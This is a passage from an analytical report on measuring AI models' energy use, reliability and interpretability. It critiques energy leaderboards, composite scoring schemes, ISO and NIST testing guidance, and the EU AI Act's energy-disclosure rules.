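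Few developers have taken up the offer. The December 2025 leaderboard has no Claude or Gemini models, and its only OpenAI models are ones anyone can download. ML.ENERGY is similarly limited. Companies can use its software privately, but it can't measure queries to a closed model in someone else's data centre, as the University of Michigan's *AI energy use* explains.

### Two rules for the same stars

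The AI Energy Score's documentation defines its star ratings in two conflicting ways, in consecutive sentences. Under the first definition, the range of energy use is split into five equal bands, and a model's band determines its stars. Under the second, the 20% of models that use the least energy get five stars and the 20% that use the most get one.

Suppose five models use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 units of energy. The range is 99 units, so each band is 19.8 units wide, and every model below 20.8 gets five stars:

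| Energy used | Stars with equal energy bands | Stars with equal fifths of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

Bands of equal width obscure a fourfold difference in energy use between the first model and the fourth. Putting an equal number of models in each of five bands makes that difference visible, but it would also spread five nearly identical models across the whole scale.

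The leaderboard's star ratings for small text generators fit equal bands. They also fit a separate set of bands for each test date, although according to the documentation, old models will be re-rated at every update. SmolLM3-3B, tested in December 2025, has five stars and uses 18.35 Wh per 1,000 queries, while Gemma-2-2b-it, tested in February 2025, has two stars and uses 18.64 Wh. SmolLM3-3B uses under 2% less energy, but a buyer would conclude from the stars that it is much more efficient.

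Among the 12 small text generators tested in December, granite-4.0-h-tiny used 81.82 Wh and no other model used more than 35 Wh. Its high energy use widened the star-rating bands so much that the other 11 models all got four or five stars. Without it, SmolLM3-3B would drop to three stars, and gemma-3-4b-pt would drop from four to one.

Stars can't be compared across size classes either. Llama-2-70b has five stars in the class for the largest models but uses 1,649 Wh per 1,000 queries, while Phi-4 has one star in the class for the smallest models and uses 29 Wh. Buyers are better off ignoring the stars and using the watt-hours, which the leaderboard also gives. If a standard needs stars, it should define them by fixed limits in watt-hours.

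### Does reasoning take 100 times the energy, or 30?

In December 2025, the AI Energy Score published results for 40 open models, including reasoning models. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported on 4 December that reasoning models used 100 times as much energy on average as models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off. A day later, Metz and Bass (2025) gave the figure as 30 times in *Fortune*'s version of the article.

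The difference seems to come from one model, a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1. The Star's copy of the article (2025), which has the average of 100, reports that this model used 308,186 Wh for 1,000 prompts with reasoning on. The *Fortune* version gives 7,626 Wh, which matches the leaderboard. The model used 50 Wh with reasoning off, so its ratio is about 6,200 using The Star's figure and about 150 using *Fortune*'s. The two versions give the same figures for the other models. A single wrong entry therefore probably tripled the headline average, but it would hardly have changed a median.

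The corrected average still covers wide variation between models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used over 500 times as much energy with reasoning on as with it off. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used only 1.6 times as much at its highest reasoning level as at its lowest.

The 500-fold figure is probably so large mainly because the replies without reasoning were very short. Phi-4 used 18.4 Wh per 1,000 queries with reasoning off, or 66 joules per query. Yang and Armour measured about 10 joules per token for a model of similar active size that served one request at a time, though on a larger server. At that rate, Phi-4 would have written about 3,400 tokens per reply with reasoning and only about seven without. Even at a third of that energy per token, the replies without reasoning would have been about a sentence long. Customers who switch reasoning off usually still want a full answer, so they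 would save much less energy than the 500-fold figure implies.

Chung and colleagues found that, averaged across models, replies to science problems used 25 times as much energy as chat replies, but this figure includes the effect of harder questions as well as reasoning. A buyer deciding whether to turn reasoning on for a given job needs a test of the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off. Yang and Armour ran this kind of test and found a 3.7-fold increase in energy use.

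### Eighty-six models on seven benchmarks

Yang and Armour's study is the best evidence so far on how much energy different open-weight models need for work of a given quality. They tested 86 models from 11 families, with between 0.8 billion and 400 billion parameters. Many can run with or without reasoning, which brought the total to 134 configurations. Two of the seven benchmarks tested mathematics, and the others tested instruction following, general knowledge, science, programming and tool use.

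They used six hardware platforms, from a gaming card to the eight-chip server, and kept each one fully loaded. They measured the chips' energy use while the models answered the benchmark questions, so each energy figure and its score come from the same work. They also capped each response at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. If a model reached the cap before giving its answer, the question counted as wrong.

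**Most configurations used more energy than their score required.** The main comparison covered 82 configurations, with models sorted into three groups by the memory they need. Only 21 configurations were on their group's Pareto frontier, meaning that no other configuration in the group beat them on score or energy without doing worse on the other. The rest used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy, depending on the group, as another configuration that scored at least as well.

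In the worst case, two models with similar scores differed in energy use by a factor of 27. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh per benchmark run, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh.

The frontier is fairly stable. Yang and Armour repeatedly resampled the scores and varied the energy figures by 7%, the typical difference between repeat runs, and 18 of the 21 models stayed on the frontier at least 85% of the time.

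**Reasoning always uses more energy but doesn't always improve the score.** Across 44 pairs of configurations with the same model and hardware, turning reasoning on raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost a median of 0.7. In eight of the 44 pairs, the score was lower with reasoning on. In each group, a configuration without reasoning came within five points of the top score using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

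Some of the losses come from the output limits. Reasoning raised the share of answers that hit the limit from 3% to 17%, and the share was 25% to 62% for the four Qwen configurations with the largest losses. Those models might have reached the right answer with a higher limit, but they would also have used more energy, so the 3.7-fold increase applies only with these limits.

**Token counts are a poor substitute for measuring energy.** Ranking configurations by token count puts 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use, compared with 50% for random guessing. Energy per token varies three- to tenfold between configurations, almost independently of token count. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote nearly the same number of tokens without reasoning, but their energy use differed 23-fold. Of the 25 configurations on the frontiers for score and energy across all number formats, only 10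 were also on the frontiers for score and tokens. The number of parameters a model uses per token predicts energy even less well.

**The output limit can change the ranking.** Yang and Armour reran four reasoning models with output limits of up to 128,000 tokens. On AIME 2026, the mathematics exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit. Raising the limit above 32,000 tokens added 7 to 25 points on this exam. Across the exam and the programming benchmark, it multiplied energy use by 1.1 to 6.1. For the last doubling of the limit, each extra point on the exam took 1 Wh with Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh with GLM-5.3-Flash.

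The right limit depends on the user. A company that wants quick answers needs results at a low limit, while a mathematician with a hard problem needs results at a high one. Publishing results at only one limit implicitly favours one of these users.

**The models ranked almost the same on different hardware.** The researchers ran the middle group of models on four platforms. The others used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy as the reference machine, but the rankings had a correlation of 0.99. The same models were on the frontier on every platform, give or take one.

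### What a standard could borrow, and its limits

If energy rankings hold across machines, a testing body needs only one reference platform to rank models, and buyers with different hardware can still use the list. Buyers who need to predict an electricity bill would have to measure energy use on their own machines.

A correlation of 0.99 does not guarantee that two similar models will keep the same order, however. The energy figures vary so widely that small changes can leave the overall ranking largely intact. On the GH200 platform, configurations used 0.61 to 0.77 times as much energy as on the reference machine, depending on the number format. Two models in different formats could therefore swap places if their energy use differed by less than about a quarter.

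All six platforms also use Nvidia chips and the same serving software, so the result may not hold for other hardware, such as Google's own chips. Chung and colleagues found larger shifts even between two generations of Nvidia chips when they required the same speed from both. The newer B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the H100 for language models, but individual results ranged from 82% less to 53% more.

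Load affects energy use more than the choice of machine does. Yang and Armour's figures apply to a server that always has requests waiting, but real services are sometimes less busy. Serving one request at a time raised energy per token by 2.9 to 18.5 times, so two configurations that use the same energy at full load could differ about sixfold when serving one request at a time. A standard should therefore require results at full load and at one lighter load, and require both loads to be stated.

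The study counts only the energy used by the chips, which made up 58% of Google's total. This is a bigger problem for comparing machines than for comparing models on one machine. Nvidia's small GB10 computer used 0.61 times as much energy as the reference card when only its graphics processor was counted, but 1.03 times as much when the rest of its package was included. The reference card's figure included its memory and the GB10's lower figure did not, so the apparent saving came from a difference in what was measured.

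Any published energy figure should come with the score from the same run, the load, the output limit and whether reasoning was on. Yang and Armour publish score and energy separately, because a single ratio can favour models that use little energy but score poorly.

Developers of closed models could produce the same figures without revealing the models' parameters. Electricity costs would not be an obstacle, since the chips used about 1.34 megawatt-hours for Yang and Armour's entire study, or roughly $268 worth at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

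## Combining the three into one score

Many buyers who compare models on reliability, interpretability and energy use would prefer a single rating, and there is a good case for giving them one. A procurement officer with thirty models and fifteen columns of figures will probably read only two or three columns. Anyone who picks a model weighs its properties against one another anyway, and a published formula at least lets other people see and dispute the weights. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, write that trustworthiness scores are already moving into compliance claims and procurement decisions.

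### Weights and scales

Suppose a buyer is choosing between three models, and everyone accepts the same interpretability test:

| | Tasks completed correctly | Interpretability score | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 0.70 | 10 Wh |
| Model B | 95% | 0.62 | 5 Wh |
| Model C | 90% | 0.50 | 1 Wh |

Percentages and watt-hours need a common scale before they can be averaged. Min–max scaling gives the best model on each measure a 1, the worst a 0, and the others proportionate scores in between. For example, model B's energy score is (10 − 5) / (10 − 1), or 0.56. Fixed scaling leaves the first two columns unchanged and scores energy as 1 minus the ratio of energy used to a chosen limit.

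| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.33 | A, B, C |
| Min–max, 60% of the weight on energy | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 | C, B, A |
| Fixed scale with a 10 Wh limit, equal weights | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | C, B, A |
| Fixed scale with a 100 Wh limit, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | A, B, C |

Changing the weights reverses the order, and so does changing the scale while keeping the weights equal. Every rule sets how much of one measure is worth a given amount of another. Under the first rule, 8 percentage points of success are worth 9 Wh, so one point is worth about 1.1 Wh. With the 10 Wh limit, one point is worth only 0.1 Wh. "Equal weights" therefore means little until somebody has fixed the scales, even though it sounds neutral.

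Min–max scores also depend on which other models are in the comparison. If a fourth model used 100 Wh and fell within the range of A, B and C on the other two measures, the energy scores of those three would all be close to 1, and the second rule would put A first again. *Seclens* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws, avoids this by using fixed caps, and it sets the weights according to the user's role. Somebody still has to choose the caps, and the last two rows of the table show how much that choice can affect the result.

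### Minimum thresholds

An average lets a good energy score make up for a dangerous failure rate. Suppose a model deletes a customer's records on 1% of tasks. Under the third rule, it could offset all of those failures by saving 0.1 Wh per task. Rabanser and colleagues kept the severity of failures out of their reliability average for a similar reason. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would be zero if any score were zero, but would barely change if a score fell from 0.99 to 0.98.

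Minimum thresholds prevent this. The buyer first rejects every model that falls below a required level, then ranks the rest. If the buyer requires 95% success, they reject C however little energy it uses.

The test has to be large enough to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Sokolov and colleagues propose three verdicts: pass if the whole confidence interval is above the threshold, fail if it is all below, and undecided if it includes the threshold. With 500 independent tasks, A's 95% interval would be roughly 97% to 99%, so it would pass. C's would be roughly 87% to 93%, so it would fail. B's would be roughly 93% to 97%, so it would be undecided and the buyer would have to test it further. Rare catastrophic failures need a separate threshold and far more runs.

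### Score per unit of energy

Dividing a score by energy avoids weights altogether, but it favours cheap, weak models. Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026), in *Tug of Watts*, measured the accuracy and energy use of 13 language models on medical questions. These are four of the 13, before fine-tuning, ranked by accuracy per kilowatt-hour:

| Model | Accuracy | Energy for the test | Points per kWh | Rank of 13 |
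|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.7% | 0.012 kWh | 3,390 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-270m | 24.9% | 0.015 kWh | 1,660 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.1% | 0.060 kWh | 1,150 | 11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.7% | 0.077 kWh | 970 | 13 |

The most accurate model comes last. Gemma-3-270m does about as well as guessing, yet it ranks above a model that gets 69% right. This happens because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while energy use can fall by any factor. A program that answered "C" to every question would get about a quarter of four-option questions right while using almost no electricity, and would score higher than all 13 models.

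The ratio of energy use to success rate makes sense when a wrong answer does no harm beyond the energy it wastes. If software can check each answer and the model can try again until it succeeds, with the same chance p of success each time, the average energy per correct answer is the energy per attempt divided by p. A hospital can't use a model that way, because it has no list of correct answers for its patients to check the model against.

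Some ratios use power instead of energy, so they leave out how long the model takes. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that can run on local machines. Accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold in two years, while accuracy per joule improved 18-fold in 16 months. Better models contributed about the same factor to both gains, but better hardware contributed a factor of 1.7 to the per-watt gain and 5.9 to the per-joule gain, because newer chips also finish sooner. Accuracy per watt matters for a laptop that might overheat, but a buyer concerned about the electricity bill needs accuracy per joule.

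### The Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier needs no weights or ratios, because it excludes a model only if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. Sudhi and colleagues tested each of their models before and after fine-tuning, and only 9 of the 26 versions were on the frontier for accuracy and energy. A buyer who cares only about those two measures can ignore the other 17.

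The shape of the frontier also shows a buyer where further gains in accuracy start to need much more energy. In *HoliBench* (2026), which compared 15 language-model configurations on summarisation, the energy needed for each extra point of accuracy rose sharply above about 80%. But the frontier has to come from work similar to the buyer's own. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) found that the make-up of the frontier reversed between two sets of documents.

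The frontier can include very poor models, so the buyer still has to choose among those on it. The model that uses the least energy is on the frontier unless another ties with it, so Llama-3.2-1B qualifies with 41% accuracy. Models that narrowly miss the frontier are excluded along with bad ones. Qwen3-4B is off it because it scored one point below Llama-3.1-8B and used about 5% more energy, even though the difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. Adding measures makes the frontier less selective. A, B and C are all on it because each step up in reliability and interpretability requires more energy.

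Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, criticise the frontier for these reasons and propose two ratings from 1 to 5 instead. One, called CIRC, measures how far a model is from an ideal with the best accuracy and the best efficiency, both on min–max scales:

distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − efficiency)²)

The other method, OTER, fits a curve to all the models and compares each model's accuracy with the accuracy the curve predicts from its energy efficiency. On a test of summarising code, the most accurate of 22 models, granite-8b-code-base-4k, looked weak under CIRC, with a score of 2, but excellent under OTER, with a score of 5. Mehditabar and colleagues show that each method is stable when they remove a model or add a little noise, but this doesn't show which method is right.

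When Sudhi and colleagues applied CIRC to the medical results, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, with 81% accuracy, and Gemma-3-270m, with 25%, both scored 2. No hospital would regard these models as equally good, but their distances are almost the same. Qwen3-14B had the highest accuracy and the highest energy use, which puts it at a distance of 1.000. Gemma-3-270m had the lowest accuracy and nearly the lowest energy use, which puts it at 1.001.

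### AI-CARE

Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, propose a score for cases where somebody needs a single ranking:

score = α × P + (1 − α) × (1 − C)

P is performance, C is carbon emissions from training and use, and α is the weight on performance, 0.5 by default. Both P and C are min–max scaled. Santosh and colleagues calculate emissions by multiplying energy use by a fixed 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. This constant cancels out in the scaling, so the score in effect combines performance and energy use. They also plot performance against carbon emissions to show the Pareto frontier.

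By default, if only two models are compared and one performs better while the other emits less carbon, both score 0.5, however large the differences are. A model with 99% accuracy would tie with one that has 50% accuracy and emits 1% less carbon.

Santosh and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers with five standard datasets, from handwritten digits to a 100-category set of photographs. They trained every model for only ten passes through the data, because they wanted to show relative trade-offs, not peak accuracy. The score has no term for interpretability, and its performance term is ordinary accuracy or a similar measure, so it doesn't measure consistency or robustness.

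### The Lorenz-curve metrics

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists SAFE, a set of metrics whose developers want to provide a "summary score" of an AI application. The OECD states that it neither vets nor endorses the catalogue's entries.

The metrics are based on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to measure inequality. Suppose three houses are worth 1, 3 and 6 units, or 10 in total. Adding up their values from cheapest to dearest gives running shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. From dearest to cheapest, the shares are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. If a model wrongly ranks the middle house as the cheapest, adding up the true values in the model's order gives 0.3, 0.4 and 1. The accuracy metric is the gap between the dearest-first curve and the model's curve, divided by the gap between the dearest-first and cheapest-first curves:

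((0.6 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.4)) / ((0.6 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.4)) = 0.8

A perfect order scores 1 and a reversed one scores 0. For robustness, the tester compares the model's predictions before and after disturbing the data. For explainability, the tester compares predictions with and without some of the input factors.

The metrics' names can be misleading, even though their shared formula makes them look easy to combine. "Sustainability" in the catalogue means robustness to unusual or manipulated data, so the set has no energy metric. The catalogue describes explainability as a matter of human understanding, but the formula measures how much the predictions depend on particular factors.

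The metrics also consider only the order of the predictions. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested a model that predicts the salary growth of bank employees, after swapping the top and bottom 5% of the input data. The model's robustness was 0.76 when measured by the order of its predictions, but 0.04 by a measure that uses the predicted values. A bank that only wants to rank its staff could use the first figure, but a bank budgeting for salaries needs the second.

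Sokolov and colleagues examined a combined score built from accuracy, explainability and robustness. The tester measures each property at increasing levels of disturbance, averages every possible combination of the three results, and then averages those averages. The score depends on the averaging method. One logistic regression model, tested on 300 people from a German credit dataset, scored 0.70 with a root-mean-square average, 0.63 with an arithmetic mean, 0.54 with a geometric mean and 0.38 with a method based on distance from an ideal. If a regulator set the pass mark at 0.60, the model would pass under the first two methods and fail under the other two. A second model, a random forest, scored higher under all four methods, so the choice of method did not change which of the two models ranked first.

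### The 2025 comparison at matched performance

Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, come closest to combining all three properties. They trained three types of neural network to similar predictive performance on each of three datasets, about credit, income and diabetes. This is a good design, because differences in the other properties then can't simply reflect a more accurate model. They took 21 measurements, scaled them so that 1 is best, and averaged them into scores for explainability, fairness, sustainability and robustness. The overall score is:

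responsibility = (explainability + fairness + sustainability + robustness) / 4

On the credit data, the simplest network scored 0.84, a second design called TabResNet scored 0.75, and a transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.64. If the score left out sustainability, the transformer would move from last place to second, with 0.77 against 0.79 for the simplest network and 0.67 for TabResNet.

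The transformer's sustainability score was 0.25, but its score for estimated carbon emissions alone was 0.97. The other three parts of the sustainability score count parameters and arithmetic operations, and the transformer scored close to zero on all three. These counts largely reflect the size of the network, so averaging the four parts penalised size three times. If the sustainability score measured only carbon emissions, the transformer would score 0.82 overall, just behind the simplest network.

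Nguyen and Do recommend the four-part profile over the single score. Their results cover small networks that process tabular data. Neither they nor the developers of AI-CARE and the Lorenz-curve metrics tested their combined scores on large language models.

### One setting can change all three properties

The three properties often change together, but a weighted average treats them as separate. Longer written reasoning can make a language model more accurate and easier to monitor, but it can also use several times as much energy. Models A and C could be the same model, with long reasoning switched on for A and off for C. A single rating for "the model" would then have no clear meaning, because the customer decides which setting to use.

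Running a model several times can also increase reliability, but it uses more energy. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three answers is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 of the time, or about 90%, and uses three times the energy. The gain is smaller when the model keeps making the same mistake, as agents often do.

Reliability tests use energy too. The 30,000 runs without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 300 kilowatt-hours with model A, as much as a month of service at 1,000 tasks a day. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $60. This is a small amount for a widely used model, but it is a reason not to repeat the full test after every minor update.

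### When one score is defensible

A single score is defensible when it serves one purpose and real costs determine how its parts are weighted. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, A's electricity costs 0.2 cents per task, B's 0.1 cents and C's 0.02 cents. Adding the expected cost of failures gives a total cost per task, with no need to choose weights separately. A is the cheapest if a failure costs more than 3.3 cents, C is the cheapest if it costs less than 1.6 cents, and B is the cheapest in between. A is therefore the cheapest for an airline that pays a clerk $5 to fix each failure.

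Interpretability has no such price, so the buyer should treat it as a requirement that depends on the job. For a lending model, the requirement might be that an auditor can trace a refused loan to the factors behind it. The buyer can then take the models that meet this requirement and the safety thresholds and rank them by cost.

A public rating for all buyers is much harder to defend, because a failure that is trivial for one buyer may lead to a lawsuit for another. If a standards body publishes one, it should use fixed scales, apply minimum thresholds first and show the separate results beside the total. It should also report how the ranking changes under other weights, much as *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) gives its combined score at three different weights. The single score is a harmless summary if one model leads under every reasonable weighting, but buyers need to see the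 separate figures if the leader changes.

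## Standards bodies and reporting laws

A public rating with fixed scales and minimum thresholds would need a body with the authority to set them. Four kinds of organisation can turn a metric into a standard, but only legislators can require companies to use it.

| Who sets it | What they produce | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| International standards bodies | Definitions, requirements and test methods, agreed by consensus | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to them |
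| National measurement institutes | Guidance on how to measure, and tests they run themselves | Nobody, with the same exception |
| Benchmark consortia | Tasks, software and scoring rules | Companies that choose to submit results |
| Legislators | Duties to measure, document or publish | Every company the law covers |

The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish their AI standards jointly. MLCommons describes its own benchmarks as a complement to theirs. ISO sets broad objectives, and a consortium such as MLCommons turns them into precise metrics that it can update quickly. This division of work makes sense because international agreement is slow and benchmarks such as τ-bench need frequent repairs. But it also means that the consortium chooses the numbers, as MLCommons did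 with the grade limits for AILuminate.

A voluntary standard can acquire legal weight. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows a harmonised standard for it, which is one that European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to prove that it meets the requirement. The people who write the standards therefore strongly influence what the law requires in practice. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

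### Reliability in the ISO documents

ISO and the IEC have defined reliability more than once. According to Princeton University, ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness, defines it as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given period under given conditions. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) attributes a different definition, the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", to ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms.

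The first definition is more useful to a buyer because it makes reliability depend on the stated conditions. If those conditions are "printed invoices only", the invoice model that fails on handwriting is perfectly reliable, and the one that fails at random is not. But neither definition includes a formula, a number of runs or a pass mark, so two companies can both use the ISO wording and report figures that nobody can compare.

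The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI is meant to cover methods. It is only partly finished:

- **Part 2**, an overview of testing, came out in November 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as requirements and guidance for applying an older series on software testing to AI. Testers use the risks of a system to choose suitable tests.
- **Part 3**, on verification and validation, was still a draft in April 2026, when the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* listed it.
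- **Part 8** is about systems that answer text prompts with text, so it matters most for language models. ISO still had it as a working draft in June 2026. It is to cover quality assessment, including safety, and how to interpret and document the results.

Choosing tests by risk is sensible for a single product, since a medical chatbot and a game need different tests. But it does little to help people compare products, because two companies could both follow Part 2, rate their risks differently, and run tests with nothing in common.

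### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance for people who evaluate language models and agents. It is structured like a protocol, with steps for defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, then running the evaluation, then analysing and reporting the results. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

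Much of the draft addresses problems described in earlier sections. By Princeton's account, it recommends that evaluators document their settings, look for bugs in the benchmark and qualify their claims. It warns that a statistical analysis may miss the effect of the prompt's format. It also suggests publishing results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts of what the model did.

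Princeton's main criticism is that the draft concentrates on capability. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, an earlier voluntary guide, treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of every other kind of trustworthiness, yet the draft does not make reliability an objective in its own right. The researchers asked for several changes:

- **Repeated runs.** The draft treats the number of attempts per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton wants several runs to be a basic requirement, since nobody can measure consistency from one.
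- **Altered conditions.** Evaluators would rephrase prompts, change data formats and inject faults on purpose.
- **Stated confidence.** Evaluators would record how confident the agent is and compare that with its results. The draft has nothing on this.
- **Severity.** Reports would show the worst outcomes and the spread of harm as well as the average.

Princeton also wants the guidance to warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliable performance. This is the easiest request to justify, because it requires no extra runs and would stop a common overstatement. The other requests require more testing. Five runs under normal conditions and five under each of three altered ones make 20 runs instead of one, so NIST could reasonably recommend the full set only for agents that act without supervision.

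The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), does not cover tests of agents. For agent reliability, it refers readers to other publications, including NIST AI 800-2 and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues. But Princeton has complained that the NIST draft includes too little on reliability, which leaves evaluators relying on the research paper rather than either guide.

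PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST also tests models on data they have not seen, through a programme called AITE that starts with models that read images as well as text. A measurement institute that runs every model itself on hidden questions can keep the prompts and scoring constant and the answers out of the training data, neither of which written guidance can do alone.

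### No official score for interpretability

No official standard appears to set a numerical measure of interpretability or explainability. The ISO and IEC specification on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 6254, describes approaches to making systems explainable but does not give a scale for scoring them.

A European Defence Agency working group tried to list a definition and a metric for each property of a trustworthy AI system. For explainability, it took the definition from ISO/IEC 22989 but had to borrow the metric from a research paper. That metric scores a piece of information by how well it helps to answer a fixed set of questions. For interpretability, the entry under "metrics" refers to two methods, LIME and COVAR.

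LIME produces explanations but doesn't measure how good they are or how interpretable the model is. A supplier could therefore meet this entry by running LIME and attaching the output.

The same list has no metric for sustainability, defined there as more efficient use of energy. Energy already has standard units, so the lack of one can't be the reason. Someone still has to define the measurement boundary and the unit of work, and the EU has begun to look at both.

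### Energy in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains the most specific legal duty to record a model's energy use. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind the major chatbots. Annex XI requires their technical documentation to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If a provider doesn't know the figure, it may estimate it from the computing resources used.

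The duty has applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The EU AI Act doesn't say how to calculate the energy consumption figure required by Annex XI, so two providers could use different measurement boundaries. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set calculation methods in a further legal act to make documentation comparable. A fixed method would make the figure something like a standard metric without changing the AI Act itself.

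Annex XI could help a regulator compare two models, but a company choosing between them would still not see the results. Providers give the documentation to the authorities, who must keep it confidential, and the Green Software Foundation points out that nothing requires publication.

### The exemption for missing data

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of guidelines that industry, academics and civil society drew up. Providers use its documentation form to report energy use in training and, where applicable, in operation. But they may leave the figure out if they lack "critical information" from the company that supplies their computers or chips.

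Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman about this exemption. He argues that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

The argument about the text is strong, because the Act already allows an estimate when data are missing. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for 10 million chip-hours, and the cloud company won't disclose how much electricity they used. The developer still knows how many hours it paid for. An eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the servers ran at between half and full power, in a building with a PUE between 1.1 and 1.5, the training took between 7 and 19 gigawatt-hours. That range is wide, but a regulator could use it to judge whether the model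 needed closer attention. A provider has a better excuse if it bought training as a service and doesn't know which chips were used.

The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it. On that reading, a clause that conflicts with the Act stays in the Code as long as the rest is good enough. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU.

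Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* says she asked the Commission to address the energy rules specifically, explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and say how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act. The document also says the Act requires providers to keep their energy information up to date, so the Green Software Foundation is probably wrong to call the duty one-time documentation.

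The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). She cannot compel the Commission to act, so the outcome put some pressure on it but did not itself remove the exemption.

### A measurement framework and a possible label

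The Commission has also paid for a study of how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. In April 2026 it opened a consultation for the study, with a 15 May deadline, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). It approached companies that develop or deploy AI, along with their suppliers. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the questions covered how easily companies can get data on training and everyday use, and which performance indicators would be suitable.

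The choice of indicator can reverse a ranking, so companies have a reason to argue for the one that favours their own models. The suppliers' answers could also be relevant to the Code's exemption, because developers have little reason to leave out energy data if cloud companies can easily provide it.

Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says that the Commission's AI Office will publish a summary of the responses without quoting anyone directly. The study's results do not appear to be public yet.

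The study is also meant to support the design of an energy and emissions label for AI. But the Commission lacks a legal basis for one under the AI Act, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*. This fits the Act's treatment of energy data, which developers must file with the authorities but need not show to customers. The EU's labels for fridges and washing machines rest on a separate regulation, and a compulsory label for AI models would probably need a new law too. A voluntary label would not need one, but developers with poor results could decline to take part.

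### Grades for data centres

The EU is further along with data centres. On 21 September 2026, the Commission proposed a common rating scheme that would grade each data centre from A to G. *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from ManagEnergy, an EU programme for local energy agencies, says the scheme is meant to make energy and water use more transparent, make data centres in the same region easier to compare, and encourage the use of low-carbon energy and waste heat.

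The rating was still a proposal when ManagEnergy described it in October. Minimum performance standards are at an earlier stage. A consultation on them runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027.

The scheme rates data centres because EU energy law already requires their operators to report on energy performance, and because each building has its own meters. One data centre may run hundreds of models for different customers, along with websites and video streaming, and its electricity bill doesn't show how much each used. A large developer also runs one model across many data centres, some outside the EU.

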